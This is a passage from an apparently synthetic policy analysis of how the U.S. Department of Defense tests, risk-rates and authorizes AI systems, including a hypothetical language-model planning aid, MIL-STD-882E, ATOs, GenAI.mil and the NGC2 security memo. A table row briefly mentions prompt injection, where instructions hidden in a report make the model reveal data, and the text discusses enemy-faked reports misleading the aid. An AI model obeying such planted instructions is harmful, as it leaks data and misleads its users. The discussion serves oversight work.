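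The manual excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards) and other advanced types of AI. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because this is the most mature area for operational testing. Oddly, it still requires test plans to account for "hallucinations", which its glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

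Leaving generative AI out is defensible because test procedures for it were immature, and a rule prescribing poor methods could have given officials false confidence. But the Pentagon has fielded these systems without waiting for the methods to mature. The manual therefore gives less protection to an officer who uses the invented planning aid than to one who uses a simple image classifier, even though the classifier is easier to test.

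The Department of Defense promised to update the manual once procedures for the excluded types had matured. Fifteen months later, DOT&E wrote that it and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" test and evaluation "policy, guidance, and manuals." The office set no date and did not say whether the new rules would cover generative AI.

Other guidance fills only part of the gap. The 2025 guidebook for developmental testers also leaves generative AI to later editions. The manual gives the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office duties that include issuing guidance and best practices for testing AI, and the office has published test frameworks and a toolkit for generative AI. These can help a willing test team choose methods, but they don't replace a duty to keep independent data or to argue for performance across the full space.

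Agencies must still list test limitations, because the exclusion applies only to the AI manual and this duty comes from a separate instruction on operational testing. The agency that tested the invented aid must therefore report that its tests included no mountain terrain and no repeated runs, but it has no official method for deciding what else to list.

### A smaller office and a shorter list

DOT&E now has far fewer people to read these plans and reports. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Of the 126 posts, 106 were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). His memo also ended the office's contractor support within seven days.

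Hegseth gave efficiency and speed as his reasons. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops, and he put the saving at $300 million a year. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in November 2025 he explained his wider changes to weapons buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk here is the chance that a programme buys something flawed, and operational risk is the danger to troops and missions.

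There is a serious argument for fielding sooner, because a unit that waits three more years for a better-tested system fights in the meantime with whatever it has, and may lose people as a result. But commanders can weigh that risk against the risk of using a less-tested system only if somebody has measured or at least described both, and the office that Hegseth cut is responsible for describing the flaws and gaps in new equipment.

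In *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the changes reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee testing. Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. A halt to work on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Staff believed that the cuts had raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

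This last finding is a warning from staff who had watched colleagues lose their jobs, and GAO did not identify a system that had reached troops with a hidden fault. Such a case would be hard to find, because a shortfall that nobody documented leaves no record to audit. The staffing figures are firmer evidence. GAO counts 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, a partial recovery from 30. The land warfare unit, which would most naturally cover an army planning aid, fell from 19 posts to four and had five by January. The cyber unit was back to nine of its original ten. Military Times reports that the reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

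DOT&E's oversight list shrank as well. It held between 237 and 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left the list for routine reasons, because they had finished testing, merged or ended. DOT&E removed others because it decided it no longer needed to oversee them. Even so, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to almost four, and the office lost contractor help for part of that time.

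The timing of the cuts to DOT&E's oversight drew suspicion. In the *Follow Up Letter to the Department of Defense on Weapons Testing*, which Senator Warren's office sent in October 2025, lawmakers say the Pentagon told Warren on 5 August that DOT&E oversaw 251 programmes. Two days later, the office's website showed 94 fewer, on a list dated 31 July. The lawmakers also cite press reports that the cuts were retaliation for DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system. Hegseth's memo does not mention this motive.

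DOT&E still published 43 reports in fiscal 2025, and the share of tests it rated adequate was close to normal. But the year ended only four months after the order, so much of the work predated the cuts. The share also counts only systems that DOT&E evaluated, so poor testing in a programme that has left the list cannot lower it.

New AI tools are especially likely to be missing from the list. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, explains in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that the law requires oversight of programmes above a certain cost and of any that the Secretary of Defense designates as major. DOT&E can add others. A language-model aid may cost little compared with a tank or a ship, so whether anyone outside the army reviews its test plan may depend on DOT&E, which has a few dozen civilian posts.

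The "middle tier of acquisition", a streamlined route that lets programmes skip some of the usual steps, raises the same problem. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to oversee more of these efforts, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law would otherwise require. The services' own test agencies can still test these systems and record their limitations, but DOT&E does not check those records for most of the systems.

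Congress responded with section 904 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure that each budget request for the office is large enough for the director to carry out the duties set by law. Warren and Norcross say that the section also covers money for contracts with federally funded research centres, and they argue that the GAO audit shows the Pentagon failing to meet these requirements. GAO made no formal recommendations but raised questions for Congress, including whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programmes. Congress separately gave DOT&E 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected its testing work. The office had not done so by May 2026 and was still analysing its workforce in June.

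The House version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill has a section titled "Deputy Directors of Operational Test and Evaluation", according to Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. The reorganisation abolished the senior deputy posts. Staff told GAO that these posts had given the office more standing with the military departments. The House and Senate are still negotiating the bill.

### The public record

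Anyone could read DOT&E's annual reports online until 30 July 2026, when its director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of them, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). All of the reports were unclassified. Readers now need a Common Access Card, a Pentagon identity card that requires an FBI background check.

The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure" for security, saying foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The concern has some basis. A single report that a radar struggles in heavy rain reveals little, but a program that read all 25 years of entries could assemble a list of weaknesses across the whole force in minutes.

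The measure can do little to protect reports that have been public for years, however, because any interested government has had time to copy them. The Pentagon at first took down only the pages that linked to the files, Responsible Statecraft reported, although an official told the magazine that the reports had moved to a secure network. POGO found the reports and oversight lists still on the same website on 17 August, and it has posted its own links. The restriction would do more to protect future reports, which will cover the newest AI systems.

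The legal position is also in dispute. Warren and Norcross quote a clause of section 139 under which the director must give Congress an unclassified version of any report that is classified or controlled (unclassified but still restricted by the government). The quoted words concern what Congress receives, but *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, a Military Times article of 31 August, says the office is also legally required to publish the reports online.

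Officials have restricted the reports before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they briefly took the reports off the website but still gave printed copies to news organisations. Twenty years later DOT&E created a controlled edition alongside the public one. Breaking Defense reported that DOT&E's acting head defended the decision by saying that the services would be responsible for deciding what to mark as controlled.

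At her confirmation hearing in 2025, Henninger told Warren that the office's reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible". In their letter of 12 August 2026, Warren and Norcross asked for answers by 26 August on what analysis had led to the removal and when the reports would return. They were still pressing for answers when Military Times reported on the dispute on 31 August. Neither a reply nor a restoration of the reports appears to have become public since.

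## Who may accept the risk of harm that remains?

In the United States, officials in the purchasing chain decide whether units should bear the risk of harm that remains after testing, and greater risks require approval from a more senior official. Engineers rate the risk using MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 system-safety standard. The authorizing official accepts security risk separately.

The standard covers mishaps, its term for unintended events that kill or injure people, destroy equipment or damage the environment. A truck crash is a mishap, but an attack that fails because of a poor plan is not. The Pentagon amended the standard in September 2023 as part of its plan to reduce civilian harm, according to *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing by two officials from the Pentagon's research and engineering office (DeLuca and Vega, 2024).

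### From a hazard to a risk level

Engineers first look for hazards, conditions that could lead to a mishap, by examining the system, its users and the places where it will operate. They enter each hazard in a tracking file. Gill's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a set of conference slides on what was then the standard's new edition, explains the next steps.

The engineers rate each hazard by how severe the resulting mishap could be. "Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of more than $10 million. "Critical" covers a permanent partial disability, injuries that could put three people in hospital, or a loss of more than $1 million. "Marginal" and "Negligible" cover lesser injuries and losses.

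They then rate how probable the mishap is over the system's life. The binding definitions are verbal. "Remote", for instance, means unlikely but possible. An appendix gives the percentages below as examples. Severity and probability together determine the risk level.

| Probability over the system's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
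| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth rating, "Eliminated", applies only when the hazard no longer exists, and no amount of training or warning can justify it.

Next, the engineers try to reduce the risk. The standard ranks the methods from most to least effective: choosing a design without the hazard, altering the design, adding engineered safety features, fitting warning devices, and using procedures, training and protective equipment. Engineers should avoid relying on the last group alone when the harm could be Catastrophic or Critical. After checking that the safeguards work, the engineers rate the risk again, and an official decides whether to accept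 what is left.

In the invented case, the planning aid overstated the speed of supply columns in ten of the contractor's 50 night problems. Drivers who try to keep to an impossible timetable on a dark mountain road may have a fatal crash, so the severity is Catastrophic. Estimating the probability takes more guesswork. Suppose the brigade plans 200 night moves with the aid, the error rate stays at 20%, and one faulty timetable in a hundred leads to a fatal crash. Without a safeguard, 40 faulty timetables reach the drivers, and the chance of at least one fatal crash is 33%, so the probability is Frequent and the risk level is High.

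The programme's safeguard is an order for officers to recalculate every night timetable by hand. If they miss one fault in twenty, two faulty timetables reach the drivers and the chance of a fatal crash falls to 2%, which is Probable. The risk level is still High, because under the example percentages any Catastrophic hazard is High unless its probability is below one in a thousand. A simple program that compares each timetable with the army's movement tables would help more. If it let through one fault in a thousand, the chance of a fatal crash would be 0.04%, which is Remote, and the risk level would drop to Serious.

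These ratings depend heavily on the guess that one faulty timetable in a hundred leads to a fatal crash. An engineer who guessed one in 3,000 would rate the probability as Remote with the manual recalculation alone, and nobody could use the test data to disprove either guess. Under the standard, representative numerical data are preferable, but engineers may use the verbal descriptions where no such data exist.

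A perfect test record is not enough to justify a low rating either. The contractor's 400 problems limit the rate of drafts with a route through a marked minefield to 0.75%, but the rating must cover the system's whole life. If the true rate were at that limit, the chance of at least one such route in 200 drafts would be 78%. To justify a low rating, the programme needs evidence that something else, such as an officer or a checking program, stops the bad drafts.

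### Who signs

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), also known as Instruction 5000.88, names the officials who can accept each level of risk:

- **High:** the component acquisition executive, the senior purchasing official of a military department
- **Serious:** an official at the level of programme executive officer, who runs a group of related programmes
- **Medium and Low:** the programme manager

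The programme's lead engineer must document these acceptances before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. Fielding reviews must also cover every Serious and High risk. The instruction dates from November 2020, five years before Hegseth announced his wider changes to weapons buying. Those changes may have reassigned some of the authority to accept risk, so a programme should confirm who holds it before asking for a signature.

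The user representative must formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. For a fielding decision, the standard defines this representative as a command or agency that speaks for the future users and is at the same level as the official who accepts the risk. The requirement gives a say to the side that will suffer the harm, since the users will drive the trucks and the purchasing officials will not. However, the representative may speak for dozens of units, and the commander of the hypothetical brigade may never see the file. The instruction does not require the representative to concur for a Medium or Low risk.

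The rating therefore decides how senior the official must be and whether the users have a say, and the engineers who produce it work for the programme manager. A manager whose programme is late has a reason to prefer a Medium rating. The instruction offers some protection by requiring each component acquisition executive to arrange technical reviews and to choose engineers for them who are free from the programme office's influence. Smaller programmes may draw the reviewers from their own organisation.

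Local rules can also change what a level means, because the standard allows tailored risk tables with formal approval. One U.S. Air Force supplement, for the AEDC test centre, treats the standard's Serious level as Medium. A group or division commander there can accept the risk without consulting anyone outside the centre. Someone reading "Medium" in such a file needs to know which table the engineers used.

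The signatures also cover only known hazards. An official can sign for the risk from the untested mountain roads, but not for the aid's fault with out-of-order reports, because no one has noticed that fault and it isn't in the file.

### When nobody can give a probability

Engineers can estimate how often a brake will fail by counting the failures of similar brakes. According to the standard, they cannot do this for software, because each program is different and its failures do not follow the pattern of worn parts. The standard therefore has a separate procedure for software, which uses how much control the software has instead of a probability.

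Smith's (2012) conference presentation, *MIL-STD-882E*, describes the procedure. Engineers start with a hazard and its severity, then put the software in one of five control categories. These range from category 1, where the software controls potentially dangerous equipment and nobody has a planned way to detect a fault and step in, to category 5, where it has no effect on safety. The severity and category together give a software criticality index from 1 (most demanding) to 5. The index sets the "level of rigour", which is how deeply the programme must analyse and test the software. The standard's definition of software includes commercial products, so a programme must still do this work if it buys a finished model.

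If the programme does all the required work, engineers use the results to reassess the risk. If it leaves some of the work undone, or has never specified it, the standard sets the software's contribution to risk according to its index: High for 1, Serious for 2, Medium for 3 and Low for 4. The programme manager must then document a decision. For software with an index of 1, the manager can pay for the missing work or, in words quoted in NDIA slides, "prepare a formal risk assessment for acceptance of a HIGH risk".

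This rule treats missing testing as a risk that a named official must accept. It is one of the best features of the standard because it stops a programme from taking an absence of test failures as a sign of safety when nobody ran the tests. The manager can tell that the work is incomplete without knowing the probability of failure.

But a High rating can mislead, because it might mean either that testers measured a serious danger or that the software could kill someone and nobody has finished checking it. An official needs to know which, because more testing may remove the second problem but will only confirm the first. The assessment should therefore state which work is missing and what it would have examined. The rule also depends on the list of required work, because the file shows no gap if the list leaves something out.

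### How the staff use the planning aid

A programme office would probably describe the invented aid as advisory and put it in category 4, "Influential", because officers decide what to do with its drafts. This category covers software that gives operators safety-related information for their decisions but does not require them to act to avoid a mishap.

The label fits badly because the standard uses "safety-related" for mishaps of Marginal or Negligible severity, and a route through a minefield can kill. An officer also has to reject the draft to avoid that mishap. Yet the standard's table includes a cell for category 4 with Catastrophic harm, so its drafters seem to have expected advisory software to be involved in deaths.

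The next table applies the standard's values to three ways of using the aid, assuming in each case that an error could kill.

| How officers use the drafts | Control category | Criticality index and required work | Risk level if the work is incomplete | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As one source among several | 4, Influential | 3: analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth for safety | Medium | Programme manager |
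| For critical decisions, with several independent checks on each hazard | 3, Redundant Fault Tolerant | 2: also analyse the design | Serious | Programme executive officer, with the user representative's concurrence |
| Without checking them | 2, Semi-Autonomous, or 1, Autonomous | 1: also analyse the code | High | Component acquisition executive, with the user representative's concurrence |

The last row takes some judgement because categories 1 and 2 mostly describe software that controls equipment. Category 2 also covers displayed information when a software fault would allow a mishap or fail to prevent one, and this is the closest match to advice that nobody checks. If the harm is Catastrophic, both categories give an index of 1.

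The software is the same in all three rows, and only the officers' behaviour differs. If the programme office calls the aid advisory, its own manager can sign for the missing work. If tired officers copy the drafts into orders, that decision should go to one of the army's most senior purchasing officials, who cannot accept the risk without the users' agreement. The choice of category therefore needs evidence. Testers could plant errors in some drafts during an exercise and count how many the officers catch. Even if the officers caught all of 20 planted errors, testers could say with 95% confidence only that they miss fewer than about one in seven.

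The required analysis could also reveal gaps that testing had missed. An engineer analysing the aid's architecture would trace how the software inserts reports into the model's input, and might ask what happens when reports arrive out of order. The programme would have to do that analysis if it rated the harm Catastrophic. If it rated the harm one step lower and kept the advisory label, the index would be 4, which requires only safety-specific testing.

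An index of 1 would be almost impossible to satisfy. Analysts can read conventional code line by line, but a language model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numerical weights that nobody can read that way, and commercial suppliers often keep the weights secret. The programme could buy more testing but not a line-by-line analysis, so it would have to ask for acceptance of a High risk or redesign the system around independent checks, such as the program that rejects routes through mined areas. This pressure is useful, but engineers can build checks only for hazards they have thought of.

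### Updating the standard for machine learning

The people who maintain the standard have known for years that it needs work. In January 2021 the Air Force's materiel command drafted a new edition, MIL-STD-882F. Its cover letter, quoted in Green (2023), *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, calls the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking" and says that software-safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. The draft proposed a separate criticality index for AI but left it unfinished. Green, a Navy safety engineer giving his personal views, confirmed in October 2023 that the edition in force still had no guidance on machine learning.

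The Pentagon chartered a joint working group in September 2021 to decide whether to revise MIL-STD-882E, cancel it in favour of a non-government standard, or replace parts of it. DeLuca and Vega reported that engineers had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024, and that the Air Force would publish 882F and then 882G if the group chose revision. GlobalSpec's commercial catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), still listed the September 2023 amendment as the current version in mid-2026. Programmes have begun to use language models widely since that amendment, but the standard's software tables still date from 2012.

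Engineers have proposed replacements for some of the missing tasks. Green describes a set of 14 by Bruce Nagy, a Navy engineer, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. Each task comes with questions for the developers, and the number of tasks a programme carries out depends on how much confidence it needs. An earlier presentation by Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, asked whether it is enough for a weapon with AI to be only "likely" as safe as one without it. A programme has to answer that question before it can decide how many tests are enough.

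Some critics doubt that probability ratings are a sound basis for safety. Green's slides summarise lessons from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as Roel Dobbe applied them to AI. Two of these lessons are that probabilistic methods do not guarantee safety and that reliable software can still be unsafe, as when the aid correctly follows a report that an enemy has faked. Leveson also warns that systems drift towards higher risk as people use them, for example when officers gradually stop checking drafts. On this view, engineers should set limits for the whole organisation, then check that people still keep to them.

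*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) makes the more practical criticism that MIL-STD-882E gives little guidance on which safeguards suit each level of risk. The paper proposes borrowing from ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard.

There is also a good case for keeping the standard. The Army's aviation and missile safety office uses risk management to certify equipment. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, the notice for the office's webinar from DSIAC, a Pentagon-funded information centre, says the process can accommodate new technology, though its techniques and criteria need adapting for AI. Most of the criticism concerns these techniques and criteria, such as the probability levels and the lists of software tasks, and the Pentagon can fix those tables without changing who signs. The duty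 to record each hazard and get a signature from an official senior enough for the danger applies to a language model as well as it does to a missile. If the Pentagon abandoned the standard before it had a replacement, a programme office could field the invented aid without anyone outside the office having agreed to the risk.

### Assurance claims

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes another approach for the Pentagon, which starts with what the programme wants officials to believe about the system and requires evidence for it. The team works at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the non-profit MITRE Corporation and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The framework defines an "assurance claim" as a statement that stakeholders must have enough confidence in, and an "assurance case"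 as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the claim is true. The main claim for every system is that, throughout its life and within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks.

They keep the standard's definition of risk but broaden harm to include damage to society and to the mission. Their framework would count a poor plan that loses a battle as harm, so it suits a planning aid better. They also want officials to weigh the known residual risks together with "the risks related to the understanding of risks". The latter are close to residual uncertainty, and considering them would let an official refuse a system because the evidence about it is too thin, even if nobody has identified a specific danger.

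The framework would also bring together reviews that usually happen separately. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that checks a robot for ordinary software weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both find the robot acceptable, but neither considers whether a hostile sensor input could make it move dangerously. Reviewers of the invented planning aid could overlook false reports in the same way if safety engineers left them to the security reviewers, and the security reviewers saw them as a planning problem.

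If the programme had now built and tested software that rejects routes through marked minefields, a partial case for the invented aid might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| No draft that reaches the commander crosses an area marked as mined | Tests of the checking program on known boundaries | Strong |
| Night timetables are safe for drivers | Fifty written problems, ten with errors; manual recalculation | Weak, because nobody has measured how often officers skip the recalculation |
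| Timetables are realistic on mountain roads | None | None |
| Officers catch errors in the drafts | Thirty sessions on lowland | Weak, because testers planted no errors |

An official can see from this table which beliefs have no evidence behind them, whereas a hazard file might list all four hazards as "Remote". The case would also show whether the programme had narrowed the scope to avoid the problem. Limiting the scope to temperate lowland would let the programme drop the claim about mountain roads and make the case much stronger, but the case would then provide no support for sending the aid to the mountains with the brigade.

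The framework has weaknesses. It is a proposal, and Kapusta and colleagues leave templates and worked examples to future work. They also let developers choose how to assess risk, so an argument can look sound even if the method behind it is poor. People who write a case to win approval will tend to look for evidence that supports it, so someone independent should look for flaws in it. The main claim also depends on what officials consider unacceptable, which the argument cannot settle.

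A programme could combine the framework and the standard by attaching the assurance case to the file that the risk acceptance authority signs. The authority would see the evidence behind each rating, and reviewers could challenge individual claims. For example, if the case included a claim that the invented aid always uses a unit's latest known position, a reviewer could ask how the aid chooses between two conflicting reports.

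## What does an authority to operate accept, and what does it leave out?

An authorizing official who grants an authority to operate (ATO) accepts the security risk of running a system, but not the risk of accidents. A Department of Defense guide for small businesses describes an ATO as official approval that a system's security, compliance and operation pose an acceptable level of risk to the organisation. The assessment behind an ATO is narrower than this description, which sounds like approval of the whole system.

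The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (Instruction 8510.01, 2022) would require an authorization before a missile, a payroll database or the invented planning aid began operating, whichever purchasing route the programme used. The authorizing official must be a government employee and cannot delegate the decision. Whoever appoints the official must consider the official's expertise in the technology. The instruction recommends choosing senior leaders from the organisation that owns the mission, so that the official has to balance security against the need for the system. The official can downgrade or revoke an authorization at any time.

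### From a security category to a signature

The framework has seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor.

In the first step, the organisation appoints the people responsible and sets the authorization boundary, which defines everything the decision will cover. For the planning aid, the boundary might include the staff's laptops and the software that adds reports and map data. If the commercial model runs on a cloud service that already has an authorization, the programme can rely on that service's protections.

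Next, the system's owner categorises it by the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the information. Integrity means nobody has improperly altered it, and availability means users can reach it when they need it. An enemy who read the aid's drafts would learn where the brigade plans to move, and one who altered them could send a column the wrong way. An outage would do less harm because the staff can still plan on paper.

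The category determines which security controls the programme must consider. A control is a safeguard such as a login, encryption or a log of what users do. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the catalogue contains more than 1,000 controls and that several hundred apply to most military systems. A programme built on a platform that the government has already assessed can inherit more than 80% of its controls. The programme describes the rest in a security plan and puts them in place.

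An assessor then checks whether each control is in place and works as intended. The assessor can draw on developmental and operational tests, but only to judge the controls, and records the findings in a security assessment report. The programme then writes a "plan of action and milestones", which lists the fixes it still has to make. In the invented case, the assessor finds that two laptops lack a security update and that the log doesn't record who deletes a draft. The programme promises to update the laptops before the brigade leaves and to fix the log within 90 days.

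The authorizing official receives the security plan, the assessment report and the list of fixes, and adds a decision document. If the risk is High or Very High, the chief information officer of the military department must first record whether they concur. After the decision, the programme monitors the system and reports changes.

### Five kinds of decision

Officials can refuse an authorization or limit it.

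| Decision | What it allows | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|
| Full ATO | Operational use | Up to three years; often one year if the programme's funding is uncertain |
| ATO with conditions | Operational use on stated terms, such as fixing a weakness by a certain date | The official can revoke it if the programme breaks the terms |
| Interim authorization to test | Testing in an operational environment or with live data | In the Army, it ends when testing does and lasts no more than 18 months |
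| Denial | Nothing | The programme must reduce the risk and apply again |
| Continuous ATO | Regular software updates without a new authorization for each | The programme must monitor its controls, defend the system actively and use an approved development process |

Continuous authorization is the newest of these. Carroll traces it to Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that in 2018 obtained approval for its process of building and checking software instead of for one finished version. MeriTalk reported that a later Pentagon memo called this the "gold standard" of cybersecurity risk management.

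The interim authorization can make it unclear what has already been tested. The U.S. Army's *Amplifying Guidance for an Interim Authorization to Test* (2024) forbids operational use during the interim period and warns that full, independent operational testing may require an ATO instead. A system may therefore receive a full ATO before its operational test. If the invented brigade's aid had an ATO during the two-week exercise, it would not show how the exercise went.

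### Secure software that gives bad advice

If the contractor replaced the aid's language model with one that invented every timetable at random, officers would still need to log in, the network would still encrypt drafts, and the log would still record who requested them. Every control could pass its assessment, and the authorizing official could approve the system without breaking any rule of the framework.

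The Pentagon designed the framework to address cybersecurity risk. Instruction 8510.01 defines that risk in terms of a cyber attack or breach and leaves "user or functionality testing" to a separate instruction on test and evaluation. The framework informs that testing but does not replace it.

Some of the instruction's wording is broader. Its definition of "cyber risk" covers any threat from an "event in information technology", which might include a wrong timetable. The official must decide whether the risk to operations is acceptable. But the only test results the military departments have to send to the official are about cybersecurity. An official who wanted to know whether the aid's advice was sound would have to ask for evidence that the process does not supply.

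In security, "integrity" means that nobody has tampered with the information. It is the word most likely to mislead, because in ordinary speech it suggests that the information is true. The next table applies this distinction to the invented aid.

| Question | Would a security assessment normally examine it? |
|---|---|
| Can an outsider read the drafts? | Yes, under confidentiality |
| Can an intruder change a stored report? | Yes, under integrity |
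| Can staff reach the aid during a cyber attack? | Yes, under availability |
| Can instructions hidden in a report make the model reveal other data? | Yes, if the assessor knows about this kind of attack |
| Does the aid produce a bad plan when a scout passes on an enemy's false message in good faith? | Probably not, because nobody broke into the system |
| Are its timetables right for mountain roads? | No |
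| Which location does it use when two reports arrive out of order? | No, because both reports are intact |

The accuracy of the aid's advice in the last two rows has not been established. The test agency at least listed mountains as a limitation, but the authorizing official may never see its report.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's largest deployment of general-purpose models raises the same problem. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial language models to about three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. The site began with Google's Gemini for Government, and the Pentagon later announced that it would add models from xAI and OpenAI.

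At launch, the Pentagon cleared the service for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5. Carroll explains that levels 4 and 5 both cover sensitive but unclassified information, and that level 5 adds stricter requirements for "national security systems". The impact level determines what information an officer may type into the service, but it doesn't measure whether the answers will be right.

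In its launch announcement, the Pentagon said that connecting Gemini to Google Search would make its answers reliable and greatly reduce hallucinations, but it gave no error rates for military tasks. Search can help answer a question about a public regulation, but it is much less help with the condition of a mountain road last night or a calculation that depends on a unit's own fuel records.

Measuring the accuracy of such a service would take a lot of testing. If staff used it for only 20 kinds of task, testers would need about 300 failure-free trials of each to put a 1% upper limit on its error rate for that kind of task. That is 6,000 trials for one version of one model, and millions of people will use it for far more than 20 kinds of task. That workload is a good reason not to require a complete test before anyone may use the service to tidy up an email, but it does not make an ATO evidence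 that the service's fuel estimates are accurate.

### Can conditions cover the gap?

A defender of the framework could reply that, as Carroll herself notes, the process evaluates people, procedures and technology together for a specific mission, and the same software usually needs a separate ATO for a different mission. The official can also attach conditions. For the planning aid, these might require officers to check every draft, prohibit its use outside temperate lowland, and keep the commander responsible for the plan.

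Such conditions can work well for a known gap in testing. An official who read the test report could forbid use of the aid in mountains until the agency tested it there. Software could enforce this by refusing map data from outside an approved area. Instruction 8510.01 also requires authorizing officials to inform operators of the potential effects when risks are not fully mitigated, which gives officials a way to pass the warning on.

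Conditions on use are weaker when enforcement depends on what users choose to ask, so for a service such as GenAI.mil they are mostly instructions to the user. A network can block an officer without a login, but it can't easily stop one with a login from asking an approved assistant for a casualty estimate. The programme could replace the text box with a form for a few kinds of planning request, but it would lose much of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

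The condition "Officers must check every draft" is also weaker than it sounds. The security assessor tests whether controls work, but nobody has tested whether this one does. An official cannot write a condition for a gap that nobody has noticed, such as the aid's handling of out-of-order reports.

Conditions therefore cover part of the gap, if the authorizing official gets the operational test report as well as the security package. The official should also record which conditions the software enforces and which depend on users, because only those the software enforces can be checked the way a security control is.

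### The Army's "very high risk" memo

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is an Army project to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders with real-time data. Anduril, a defence technology company, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft, and said it had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the authorizing official for Anduril and Palantir's prototype battlefield communication system, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reported for Reuters that any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and that the system did not log what users did. It also ran outside companies' applications that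 the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that the Army still needed to assess. Chiulli concluded that an adversary was likely to gain lasting access without being noticed.

Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, the first report on the memo, included the Army's reply that it had already reduced several of the risks. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities and that the developers had fixed many problems within days or weeks. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" of a normal development process. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may be true without contradicting Chiulli, whose concerns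 included the applications running on the prototype and how it controlled access.

The replies are plausible, since a prototype is meant partly to expose such faults, but they come from the companies that built the system and the service that bought it. Garciga, who reassured the public, was also the Army's chief information officer. Under Instruction 8510.01, he would have to record his view before an Army system rated High or Very High could receive an ATO.

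The programme has since grown. In July 2026 DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Army had chosen Anduril to lead the common data layer under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. An official quoted in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) said that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before operational use, and that security teams continue to scan it afterwards. If the Army does this consistently, these checks answer one of Chiulli's most serious complaints.

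The memo is a good example of what the framework can do for security. An official examined an urgent and popular project, described its weaknesses in plain language, and signed a rating that embarrassed his own service. But every weakness the press reported concerned access, monitoring or flaws in code. If the developers fixed them all, the Army would still not know how often the system's AI applications gave commanders bad advice.

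There is little public evidence on that question. DefenseScoop reported that soldiers at a 2026 exercise generally considered some of the AI applications useful, but a soldier can find a tool useful without knowing its error rate. Anduril's website, which Stone quoted, described 26 live artillery missions in which crews using the system fired faster than crews using the old one. Even if all 26 had been completed without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 11%.

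### Complaints about delay

Most criticism of the ATO process concerns its speed. Carroll quotes a 2026 remark by Hegseth that the Pentagon now treats barriers such as ATOs as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, an announcement that NGC2 is ready to expand, quotes an official who considers moving too slowly more dangerous than moving too fast.

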